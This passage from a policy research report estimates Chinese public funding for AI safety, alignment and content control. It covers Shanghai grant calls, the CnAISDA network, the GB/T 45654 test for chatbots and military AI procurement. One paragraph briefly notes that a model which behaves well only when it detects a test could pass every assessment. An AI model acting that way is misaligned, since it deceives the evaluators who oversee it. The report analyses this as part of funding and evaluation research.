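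The safety topics' concentration on robots probably reflects the funders' industrial interests. The Economic-Technological Development Area's topics in this field are mostly about humanoid robots, and many of Shunyi's are about robots and self-driving cars. Most of Haidian's 23 small grants in the second guide are for work on robotic hands. Two of these grants have titles containing *duiqi* ("alignment"), the only uses of the word among the 149 titles, and both use it in its ordinary technical sense of matching. None of the titles mentions aligning a model's goals or values.

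Two of the seven topics have listed amounts, which total 4 million yuan. The other five are two "key" projects and three projects for young researchers. Where these information technology lists give amounts, key projects receive between 1 and 5 million yuan and projects for young researchers receive 300,000. If the five follow the same scale and the foundation funds one project on each topic, all seven would cost roughly 6.9 to 14.9 million yuan over their full terms.

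This estimate is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast. Both guides have "reserve" (储备) in their titles, which suggests that the foundation is building a pool of possible projects and has not committed to funding them all. Some of the money may also come from companies. The estimate excludes category 5 topics, such as four-legged robots for urban security and the use of a language model to evaluate encryption products.

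Provincial funding can be equally hard to separate by purpose. In Hunan's 2026 guide for its key research program, a single item covers the "intrinsic *anquan*" of large models (大模型内生安全) along with new model designs, reasoning and AI for science. Another Hunan project, on watermarks and the detection of altered audio and video, is much more specific than Shanghai's direction on the same subject. The team must identify forged content with at least 97.5 percent accuracy, which may fall by no more than 5 percent when the source or setting changes, and find at least 100 users. A company must lead the project, which is meant to produce a commercial product for copyright protection and content security.

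### From a total to a safety figure

The Shanghai call is a useful test of how to split a budget because both its total and its parts are public. The result depends on which topics count, how many grants the funder awards, and which projects continue.

If the laboratory and the commission filled every place, the first phase would cost 9.75 million yuan. Safety research would receive 1 million yuan, or 10 percent, if only content detection counts as safety, and 2 million, or 21 percent, if the research direction on traceable knowledge counts too. Someone who regards content detection as content control would count only the traceable knowledge direction, which also comes to 1 million. Alignment would receive nothing under any of the three definitions.

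Counting teams instead of money gives slightly lower shares. Content detection accounts for two of the 21 projects the call allowed for, or 9.5 percent, and adding the traceable knowledge projects raises the share to 19 percent. The difference is small only because the grants are of similar size. A count of teams could be badly wrong where one team trains a large model and another writes test questions, because they would need very different amounts of money.

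The second phase widens the range. In each direction, one project with an "excellent" rating could receive more money: 1 million yuan for technical research and 250,000 for the management study. If every direction qualified, the whole program would cost 19 million yuan, and the safety share would hardly change, at 11 or 21 percent. The extreme cases are further apart:

- If every direction except content detection continued, and only content detection counted as safety, safety would receive 1 million of 18 million yuan, or 6 percent.
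- If content detection and traceable knowledge were the only directions to continue, and both counted as safety, they would receive 4 million of 11.75 million yuan, or 34 percent.

A plausible range is therefore 1 to 4 million yuan, or about 140,000 to 570,000 dollars, assuming the funder filled all the places. The lower figure could be zero if the reviewers rejected every proposal on content detection. This range is wide for a program with a clear published structure, and funding would be even harder to estimate for a laboratory with an undivided budget.

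These percentages cannot be generalized to Shanghai AI Laboratory as a whole. The commission offered the same sum for each technical direction, so the safety share mostly reflects how many of the nine directions concerned safety. The grants are also too small to pay for training a large model, which is probably one of the biggest costs at a laboratory that builds such models.

The share of staff working on safety can also be a misleading measure of safety spending because teams use different amounts of computing. A hypothetical laboratory spends 40 percent of its budget on staff and 60 percent on computing. If a tenth of the staff work on safety but use only 2 percent of the computing, safety accounts for 5.2 percent of the budget, about half its share of staff. If they use a tenth of the computing, safety accounts for 10 percent of the budget, the same as its share of staff. Whether the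 share of staff overstates or understates safety spending depends on the research. Testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one, while experiments on new training methods can need a great deal.

The number of papers is a worse measure of cost than the number of staff, because a safety team might publish several benchmarks in the time a much larger group takes to train one model and write one report on it. A defensible estimate for any of the four laboratories would require at least the number of people in its safety teams, their average cost and their share of the laboratory's computing.

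## The China AI Safety and Development Association and similar bodies

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, probably adds little or nothing to the state's spending on safety research. Researchers who studied it in 2025 saw no sign of a separate budget or staff. Its members spend public money on safety, but apparently from their own budgets and grants.

### How the network came about

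Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, describe a small group of well-connected Chinese experts who wanted a counterpart. Several Chinese panelists supported the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Competing bids followed. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared, but the government announced nothing for months.

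In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened an international network of safety institutes with ten initial members, and China was not among them. DigiChina thinks the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. CnAISDA had a website by early February 2025 and made its debut on February 11, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. (MIRI gives June 2025 as the founding date, which is wrong. Singer and colleagues published their paper that month, which may explain the mistake.)

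The network has eight named members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

The last two belong to the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues think the network structure let the government avoid choosing among the bidders. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not on the list, but Zeng takes part as a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

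CnAISDA is centered on Tsinghua University. Its address and telephone number are both there, and two of its leading figures, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, hold posts at the university. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who acts as the association's main public spokesperson, heads a Tsinghua center. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) also writes up the association's events. Tsinghua therefore probably pays the people who answer the association's telephone and write its event reports.

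The Chinese name is a better search term for grants or contracts because the English one varies, even within I-AIIG's account of the Paris launch, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). A search could still return the older website of the same name.

The association has government support, but it is unclear whether that means money or only permission to speak for China. I-AIIG wrote in February 2025 that the members had founded the association with the support of the Chinese government. Huo Fupeng was the first official to confirm this publicly, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Huo directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be the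 association's backer. Huo's appearance is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't prove it.

### Budget, staff and the flow of money

The best evidence on CnAISDA's resources comes from Singer and two colleagues, who wrote in June 2025 that it did not appear to have dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. Their October article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, stated without qualification that it lacked staff and a budget of its own, but this is weak confirmation because the article draws largely on the earlier one. Before the launch, DigiChina had looked at CnAISDA's website and Chinese social media and could not tell whether there would be a secretariat. There seems to be no later public statement on the budget, so CnAISDA could have received a small one since.

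Interviews are good evidence of how the rival bids unfolded and what the founders wanted, especially when people from competing institutions agree, but they are weaker evidence that no budget exists. An expert who speaks at the association's events may not know whether Tsinghua has set aside money for them, and may have reasons to understate the amount. Tsinghua's financial records or a legal registration for the network would be better evidence.

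CnAISDA does not appear to fund research. No call for proposals, list of awards or paper acknowledging a grant from it has come to light. It might not qualify for state grants either, because applicants normally have to be registered institutions. I-AIIG describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and does not mention a registration.

Members much more likely work on grants they already hold and use the network to present the results. A CnAISDA meeting in July 2026 fits this pattern. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated model evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for rating safety capabilities. Any state money for this research would have gone to the university or the laboratory, so adding a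 separate sum for CnAISDA based on its members' work would count that money twice.

The secretariat is the most plausible exception. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it had little to do with AI. However, it already coordinates more than 20 organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The researchers suggest that CCID may support CnAISDA in a similar way, or that it may be there to represent industrial development. If CCID does run the secretariat, its accounts would include the cost, which would be for administration.

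Britain's institute started with more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year, or roughly 480 million yuan. That annual budget is about as much as the planned budget for the AI megaproject's entire 2022 round of multi-year projects. The comparison exaggerates the gap in safety work, because CnAISDA's members have their own staff and computers, but treating the two institutes as equivalent budget items would still be misleading.

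In its launch document, CnAISDA encouraged countries to invest more in safety research and asked governments to support international research networks and scientific programs, but it offered no money for either.

### Activities and who paid for them

CnAISDA's main public activities have been meetings. More than 60 experts took part in the Paris event, and over 150 people registered on site. I-AIIG named CnAISDA as the host, with I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as organizers. Singer and colleagues instead describe the two organizers as co-hosts, which would make those institutes the most likely to have paid for the room and travel. Neither I-AIIG nor Singer and colleagues identify the source of the funds.

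In July 2025 the association organized a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI calls it the conference's first main forum or plenary to focus explicitly on safety. The speakers included a Shanghai vice mayor and CAICT president Yu Xiaohui, who warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The session's main product was a revised set of company safety commitments that CAICT had developed.

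The July 2026 meeting was smaller and closed to the public. More than 70 people attended, including foreign embassy officials and conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries. They discussed how to test the most advanced AI models, whether countries could recognize each other's safety standards, and what role safety institutes should play. Three Tsinghua units and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted the meeting. I-AIIG does not say who paid, but co-hosts usually share costs, so several public institutions may have contributed.

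Some of the same people also work through other platforms. In March 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) held a symposium in Beijing on frontier AI risks, as part of a safety program it runs with Zeng's institute. More than 50 experts discussed the outline of a report on understanding and governing those risks. Zeng co-chairs the conference's AI committee and co-leads the program. A report from this group could easily be mistaken for the work of a separate safety institute with its own budget, but much of the labor comes from people whose employers are already in the count.

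### State-linked testing and standards bodies

CAICT and its partners do more of what foreigners expect of a safety institute. The table compares them with CnAISDA.

| Body | Position | Safety work | What is known about its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Network with a Tsinghua address | Meetings, joint statements | No separate budget apparent in 2025 |
| CAICT | Institute in the industry ministry | Model tests, company commitments | Sources for safety tests unclear |
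| AI Industry Alliance | Consortium that the ministry guides | Company commitments | May be part of CAICT's accounts |
| AI safety standards group | Apparently under TC260 | Technical standards | Its leaders have other employers |

CAICT could pay for its safety tests with ministry money, research grants or fees from the companies whose models it tests. It is unclear how much comes from each source, and therefore how much of the testing counts as state funding. Suppose the ministry gives CAICT 500,000 yuan to write a test, and developers pay it another 500,000 to run the test on their models. The state has funded only half of the work, even though a state institute did all of it. CAICT's annual accounts might separate fees from appropriations, but they would be less likely to separate safety tests from its work on telecommunications and industrial policy.

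The AI Industry Alliance has close ties to the ministry. A former vice minister chairs its strategic committee, and a deputy director-general from the ministry's science and technology department attended its February 2026 plenary, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). Its funding is less clear. Singer and colleagues call it a ministry-guided consortium, but in AI Frontiers they call it a part of CAICT. If it is part of CAICT, CAICT's accounts may already include its running costs. The alliance might also charge its member companies dues, which would be private money where the members are private firms.

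Companies bear most of the cost of the safety commitments. Each signatory has to provide its own safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models, which are the subjects of the first five commitments. CAICT's part costs less. It has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, though Concordia AI finds the published summaries rather generic. It is unclear which companies have signed the revised version. Concordia AI counted five new companies in addition to the original 17, while Singer and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The website may list everyone who has signed either version.

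Standards work costs little, and its funding is hard to trace. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes a group that first met on March 31, 2026, and is apparently under the cybersecurity standards committee TC260. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency center, a police ministry research institute and a state center that evaluates information security. Their employers probably pay their salaries, so the time they spend on standards would not appear anywhere as AI safety spending.

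TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and the assessment of "AI security capability maturity". The last resembles the maturity model that Zhou's laboratory presented at the CnAISDA meeting in July. A single research project with one paid team could therefore appear in a laboratory's output, a standards plan and an international event.

None of this gives China a national testing authority. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, rate Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but they find little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other developers' models before release. It also develops models itself, so it would have a conflict of interest when evaluating competitors.

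### Is CnAISDA mainly a diplomatic front?

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris, its website was only in English in 2025, and it describes its job as representing China in talks with foreign institutes. It does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues believe that the government backed it mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. This is a reasonable inference from the timing, but interviews with experts outside the senior leadership can't establish what motivated those leaders.

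I think calling CnAISDA a "front" goes too far, because the word implies that there is no real concern about safety behind it. Its launch document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. France and India had announced their own institutes only weeks earlier without discussing whether people might lose control of advanced AI. Yao, Xue and Zeng had also warned about extreme risks before CnAISDA existed, and a government that only wanted to be represented abroad could have chosen less outspoken people.

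CnAISDA has also been fairly quiet diplomatically. China sent a smaller delegation to the February 2026 summit in India than to Paris, and made fewer speeches and announcements, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. I-AIIG reported on its attendance in India under its own name. By July 2026 China was giving more diplomatic support to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with 29 founding signatories and headquarters in Shanghai. CnAISDA has the narrower role of serving as a point of contact for foreign safety institutes.

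### Does it give safety researchers influence?

The more hopeful reading is that CnAISDA gives researchers standing and access to officials. Most of its leaders were already well connected, so testing this reading requires identifying what they gained after February 2025. Xue advised the State Council, Zeng sat on a national AI governance committee, and Xi Jinping had written Yao a public letter of praise in 2024.

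In July 2025 CnAISDA's members appeared prominently at China's main AI conference, with officials on the program. That month Yao also joined the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others in a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. Zhou became chair of the standards group the following year. But Yao's reputation could explain the meeting, and Zhou's position at a major laboratory could explain the appointment, even if CnAISDA played no part in either.

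Singer and colleagues suggest that CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's remarks about AI risk at the Politburo's April 2025 study session. Concordia AI reports that the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not among CnAISDA's named members. Zheng later warned that AI might improve itself beyond human control, so the leadership could have heard such concerns from someone outside the network. CnAISDA could have influenced the remarks through other channels, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

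In a July 2026 speech that MIRI quotes, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Observers at the conference where he spoke disagreed about how widely this concern was shared. Triolo saw a major evolution in Chinese thinking and a safety community that foreigners should take seriously. Graylin, who talked to people close to the regulators, found that officials still cared mostly about content and information security, and that loss of control was largely not a priority for company laboratories. Both may be right, since they were describing different groups of people.

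CnAISDA could affect funding most by influencing call guides. The AI megaproject's 2026 guide appeared more than a year after the Paris launch and has no alignment task. If CnAISDA's members have persuaded officials to fund more alignment research, the effect is not yet visible in the main public program for AI.

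## Funding for content security and political value alignment

China's content rules for AI are much easier to document than the funding behind them. Any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep its output within political limits, and the official test sets exact quantities and pass rates. Companies probably bear most of the cost of passing it. The clearest published figure for public funding is 600,000 to 800,000 yuan per award, for a 2025 social science topic on the value alignment of generative AI.

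### What the law requires

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven agencies issued them, including the science and education ministries, which also fund research. One article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and the accuracy of answers.

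The measures apply to training as well as output. Training data must come from lawful sources, and providers must try to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label data by hand, the provider must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report to the regulators.

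Research is exempt as long as nobody offers the resulting service to the mainland public. A university group can therefore study a model that would fail every political test. A state funder may choose to pay such a group to work on content security, but the law does not require the researchers to do it.

Services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulators. According to Concordia AI, regulators get access to the model before its release, and both the provincial and the national cyberspace authorities must approve it. Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

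### The official test

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China set out the details in a national standard, GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

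The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, including subversion, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern business misconduct, and seven concern other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
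| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items per type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

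The assessment also calls for a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, with weekly updates. The question banks need monthly updates.

Political content requires extra preparation but has no separate pass rate. Each of the eight political and public-order risks needs at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions, so these risks account for at least 400 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted question bank. If 200 of the 1,000 sampled questions concerned these risks, a model could answer half of them unacceptably and still score 90 percent overall if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is stricter, because a model may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

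A company can't pass if its model refuses to discuss politics at all. The questions a general-purpose model should answer include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. The 90 percent requirement also applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes words. Companies therefore have to train models to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of names.

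None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a weapon. An assessor could put such a request under terrorism or harm to other people's health, but a question bank could meet every minimum without including any such request. The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. According to Concordia AI, that document also mentioned long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but the 2025 list leaves them out.

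Some of the other requirements are ordinary security work. Providers must check their models regularly for backdoors and monitor inputs for adversarial attacks. A company's spending on compliance with the standard would therefore combine at least three of the five categories: errors, attacks and content control.

The next standard in this area will cover agents. On June 27, 2026, the Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) ordered work on a mandatory standard for the *anquan* of AI agent applications, to be completed in 18 months. The office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is responsible for it, and the drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency center. The plan lists no older standard to be replaced. It includes the new standard's title but no description of what it will cover, so the standard could deal mainly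 with attacks, with content, or with agents that exceed their instructions.

It is unclear how strictly companies follow the existing rules. In December 2025, CSET interpreted China's generative AI standards as a response to leaders' worries about output the party finds objectionable. It doubted that companies rushing to release new models would follow all of the standards.

### Who bears the cost

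Companies do most of the required work internally. They must filter all their training data and have a second person review every piece of labeled safety data. The question banks are small by comparison. The three minimums add up to 3,000 questions, which a modest team could write and keep up to date.

The state pays for regulators' reviews and for part of the drafting of standards. Of the 41 organizations that drafted GB/T 45654, 23 are companies, including Baidu, DeepSeek and state-owned China Mobile. The other 18 are universities, laboratories and state institutes, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a police ministry research institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory, apparently under its other name, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center. As with other standards work, the cost is probably included in staff salaries and not visible separately.

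Testing bodies also put content control under broader headings. The "AI Safety Benchmark" that the AI Industry Alliance and CAICT launched in April 2024 covers the ethics of science and technology, data security and content security. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that industry associations' projects focused more on content and data security than on the dangers of the most advanced models. Ma Jun's (马, 2026) Global Times report on a cybersecurity meeting, *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防*, similarly lists "ideological infiltration" among the new challenges of generative AI, along with contaminated data, model defects and privacy leaks.

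### Social science grants

In 2024 the National Social Science Fund offered 375 topics for major projects, normally with one award of 600,000 to 800,000 yuan per topic (全国哲学社会科学工作办公室, 2024). The 2025 call had 315 topics, with one or two awards of the same size for each. Projects can receive more if they do well in a review after two years and still have a large funding gap.

Topic 25 on the 2025 list is "research on the value alignment of generative AI" (生成式人工智能的价值观对齐研究). The fund could spend between 600,000 and 1.6 million yuan on it before any extension, or nothing if no proposal was good enough. Even one minimum award would exceed the 500,000-yuan grants in the NSFC's generative AI call.

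The title of topic 25 does not specify whose values a model should adopt. The call requires a "correct political direction", but it does so for all 315 topics, including the next one, a history of the Great Wall. Topic 25 follows several philosophy topics, such as the ethics of life and the aesthetics of AI-generated content, while the topics on party theory are mostly at the top of the list. This is weak evidence that the fund expected philosophical work rather than a plan for political control. The safest classification is "too vague to code", though category 1 (alignment) and category 4 (content control) are both defensible. In either case, the winners are more likely to write books and papers than to train a model.

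Public money has also supported papers about AI and ideology. *生成式人工智能应用引发的意识形态安全风险及其应对* (2024), by Sun Chengyu and Wang Yonggui of Nanjing Normal University, recommends stronger ideological guidance, technical support and legal safeguards. In *生成式人工智能的意识形态功能、风险及预前治理* (2024), Sun Xilong of Beijing Jiaotong University's School of Marxism proposes that the party control intelligent agents, that developers use maps of ideological knowledge to build models, and that "ideological management" agents become a central part of governance.

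| Paper or topic | Funding | Subject of the grant | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 topic 25 | National Social Science Fund, major project | Value alignment of generative AI | 600,000 to 800,000 yuan per award |
| Sun and Wang | National Social Science Fund, major project 21ZDA113 | Interpreting a party plenum held in 2019 | Not stated |
| Sun Xilong | Education ministry, 20YJA710031 | Not stated | Not stated |
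| Sun Kaiqi | Education ministry, 24YJC710065 | Online culture and students' "poverty of meaning" | Not stated |

The project numbers of the first two papers apparently begin with the award years, 2021 and 2020. If so, both grants predate ChatGPT, and the funders could hardly have intended them for chatbot research. Counting the full grants as spending on AI content control would be wrong, even though both papers are about that subject.

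A grant's title can be far from the research it supports, as with Sun Kaiqi's paper (孙, 2026) on alignment between humans and AI. Sun wants philosophers to treat humans and AI as two subjects of comparable standing. The paper's grant from the education ministry is for a study of university students through "Xi Jinping Thought on Culture", and a second grant, from Jiangsu province, is for research on political education. Someone who coded the grants by title would record ideological education and miss the paper's work on the philosophy of alignment.

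These authors mostly make recommendations about content control and do not build the systems. In *生成式人工智能意识形态风险*, for example, Zhong Hai and Qi Bing (2024) call for faster development of "core technologies related to ideology". The paper, which credits national social science funding, shows that publicly funded scholars want such technology, but it is not evidence that an engineering program exists.

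### Where larger sums could be

The sums above exclude state-built training corpora, public tenders for content-review systems, and state key laboratories attached to state media. Any of these could cost far more than a few humanities grants, but each is hard to classify for a different reason.

The 2023 measures encourage public platforms for training data and the orderly release of government data. A corpus that officials have selected for its political reliability belongs in category 4. Supplying clean Chinese text for general use counts as ordinary AI development, even if the publisher has removed forbidden material. The selection rules and the cost of applying them would help classify the funding, because collecting and storing the text may account for most of the budget.

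A laboratory inside a news organization might study content review, but it might also work on video production or automatic translation. Its total budget would be as hard to divide by purpose as those of the large AI laboratories.

Tenders are useful because they list a buyer and a price. However, a government office that buys software to screen comments on its website is not funding research. Such a contract should count as research funding only if the supplier has to develop or test new methods. Even then, software that screens what people write belongs in category 5, not category 4.

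Among ministry projects, the clearest case is still the science ministry's 2022 task on recommendation algorithms, which has no published budget of its own.

### The same training step for two purposes

Content control and the prevention of dangerous misuse rely on largely the same techniques. Developers can intervene at several points:

- Data filtering removes unwanted text before training, using keywords, human checks or a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories.
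- Refusal training shows the model examples in which the right response is to decline.
- Preference training teaches the model which of two possible answers people prefer.
- Red-team question sets show developers where more training is needed.
- Output classifiers check each finished answer and block it if necessary, without changing the model.

Preference training shows most clearly how little the method depends on the purpose. In a common version, developers first train a scoring model on human choices. If it gives answer A the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

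P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Suppose a user asks a model how to make a nerve agent. The model produces two answers: A declines, and B describes a procedure. The annotator marks A as better. Another user asks whether China should end one-party rule. This time, A declines to discuss the question, and B sets out arguments on both sides. An annotator instructed to avoid anything that might count as incitement again marks A as better.

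In both cases the training software receives a prompt, two answers (A and B) and a mark showing that A is preferred. If the scoring model first gives both answers equal scores, the formula gives a 50 percent probability that A is preferred. Training then raises A's score relative to B's. Once the gap reaches three points, the predicted probability is about 95 percent. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

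This calculation doesn't use the annotator's reason for choosing A. If the developers reversed the choice on the political question and kept the one on nerve agents, the same software would train a model to debate one-party rule and still refuse to help with weapons. They could also replace the political refusal with an answer that defends the current system, which may be closer to what regulators want because a model has to discuss many political subjects.

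### What carries over to alignment research

Much of the engineering for political content control also applies to preventing other harms. A refusal learned from a few hundred examples must also hold when a user rephrases the request, translates it or hides it in a story. Researchers who solve this problem for political questions have probably learned something about refusing weapons requests too. The paired refusal tests in GB/T 45654 are also sensible because they penalize a model for refusing harmless requests as well as for answering harmful ones. Annotation software, classifiers and experienced staff can move easily from one purpose to the other.

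A bank of 3,000 questions with recognizable right answers is little help with the hardest alignment problems. An assessor can read a political answer and decide whether it breaks a rule, but alignment researchers also want to supervise models whose work is too complex for people to judge. The questions would not reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because such a model could pass every part of the assessment.

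Political training may work against the alignment goal of making models honest. The standard calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two usually agree, but on a disputed historical event the officially accepted view may differ from the evidence in the training data. A developer who rewards the accepted view in such cases trains the model to contradict what it has learned. Chinese researchers would be well placed to test whether this makes the model less honest on other subjects.

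A refusal to discuss an event is less of a problem for honesty, since the model makes no false statement, but it leaves the model's knowledge and goals largely unchanged. The same is true of many refusals to discuss weapons, which is why a determined user can sometimes get around them.

### What refusal rates can show

Refusal rates on political questions are a good measure of how content control affects Chinese models, but they are little help in tracing its funding. A study should compare questions about Chinese politics with similar questions about other countries, since some models avoid all political arguments. It should ask each question several times in both Chinese and English. It should also record refusals, evasive answers and factual errors separately, because counting only refusals would make a model trained to give an approved answer look more open than one that declines.

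Test results also depend on whether researchers use a company's app or a downloaded copy of its model, because the standard requires services to screen what users type as well as train the model. For example, if the downloaded model refuses 10 percent of a set of political questions and the app, running the same model, refuses 40 percent, training accounts for at most 10 percentage points, and the other 30 come from filters or hidden instructions the company added. Only the training has much in common with alignment research.

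Neither figure would show who paid. DeepSeek with its own money or a state laboratory with public money could train a model to pass the test, and the two models might refuse the same questions. To attribute the behavior to state funding, a researcher would need a contract, a task agreement or at least a paper that describes the training and credits a grant for it.

### Should this money count as alignment funding?

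The best argument for counting this work as alignment research comes from the definition of alignment. If alignment means making a system do what its developers intend, then training a chatbot to obey the party's content rules is alignment when its developers intend that. Western companies also train models to follow norms that not everyone shares, and analysts usually call that alignment. It would also be hard to exclude only the Chinese version consistently, because some benchmarks, such as FLAMES, mix Chinese values with ordinary harmlessness.

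The case against including content control in a funding estimate is that most readers want to know how much China invests in keeping increasingly capable systems under human control. Content rules would create demand for compliant answers even if nobody worried about that problem and AI never became more capable. A total that included all content control could rise sharply because regulators had banned more topics. The case for including much of the social science money is even weaker, since it pays for arguments about ideology rather than work on models.

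The case against counting these projects is stronger for an estimate of this kind, but it does not justify discarding them all. A practical test is to imagine replacing the list of forbidden political topics with a list of dangerous chemicals. If the project's main result would be just as useful, the project belongs in category 1 or 3, with category 4 as secondary. An example is a method that keeps a model refusing forbidden requests when they are reworded. If the main result is the list itself, a politically selected corpus or a system for monitoring opinions, the project belongs in category 4 alone.

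The choice makes a noticeable difference because the documented alignment grants are so small. Assuming an even split, the estimate for the NSFC's two alignment directions is 3.4 million yuan. Adding the social science topic on value alignment would raise that by 18 to 47 percent, depending on the number and size of the awards, even if the funded projects involved no model training.

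## Defense and national-security funding of robustness and security research

China's armed forces have good reasons to pay for reliable AI, and military authors discuss AI's faults quite openly. How much the armed forces spend on fixing those faults is unknown. The best studies of their public purchasing cover thousands of AI requests and contracts, but don't treat robustness or AI testing as a separate category and can't include classified purchases.

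### Who can pay, and what they publish

The Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has its own Science and Technology Commission to drive innovation. According to Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, that body once belonged to the armaments department and now stands alone under the Central Military Commission. The PLA has also told its Academy of Military Science to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. Money for research on AI reliability could flow by several routes:

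- Equipment pre-research funds (装备预研基金) pay for technology that is not yet part of a weapons program.
- Defense key laboratories work inside universities and state defense companies. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, for example, has one for military data links.
- Military universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology, can support research by their own staff.
- The police and intelligence ministries have research institutes and also take part in civilian programs, as with the Ministry of State Security's trial in the cybersecurity major project.
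- Military units buy software, equipment and services through procurement, and a contract can include development work.

Procurement leaves the best public record, because the PLA posts many of its requests and award notices online. Military universities and defense laboratories publish papers, which show that research took place but not what it cost. The science ministry has issued open call guides for public security research. The pre-research funds and the military universities may also issue public calls, but these would not appear in the procurement studies, which rely on tenders, requests for quotations and similar notices. The lack of a figure for these funds therefore doesn't mean that they publish or spend nothing.

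### What the armed forces buy

CSET has produced the main studies of PLA purchasing. *Harnessed Lightning* covers 2020 and is now mostly of historical interest. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who won AI contracts, and *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA asked for.

| Study | Public records | Period | Value |
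|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 343 AI equipment contracts, from over 66,000 procurement records | 2020 | Judged roughly equal to US military spending on AI |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI-related award notices | January 2023 to December 2024 | $535.5 million for the 2,090 notices that give a value |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 AI-related requests | January 2023 to December 2024 | No total, mostly small budgets |

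These counts can't show how fast military AI spending has grown since 2020, because the older study counted only equipment contracts and the newer studies use a much wider definition. McFaul and colleagues used keywords and a language model to select any notice that might involve developing or deploying AI, so their dataset includes virtual reality, logistics systems and data collection as well as language models. It also includes "test and evaluation technologies", but they don't give the number or value of those contracts.

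In the newer dataset, award notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues report 16 percent. Contracts with a published value averaged about $256,000, or 1.8 million yuan.

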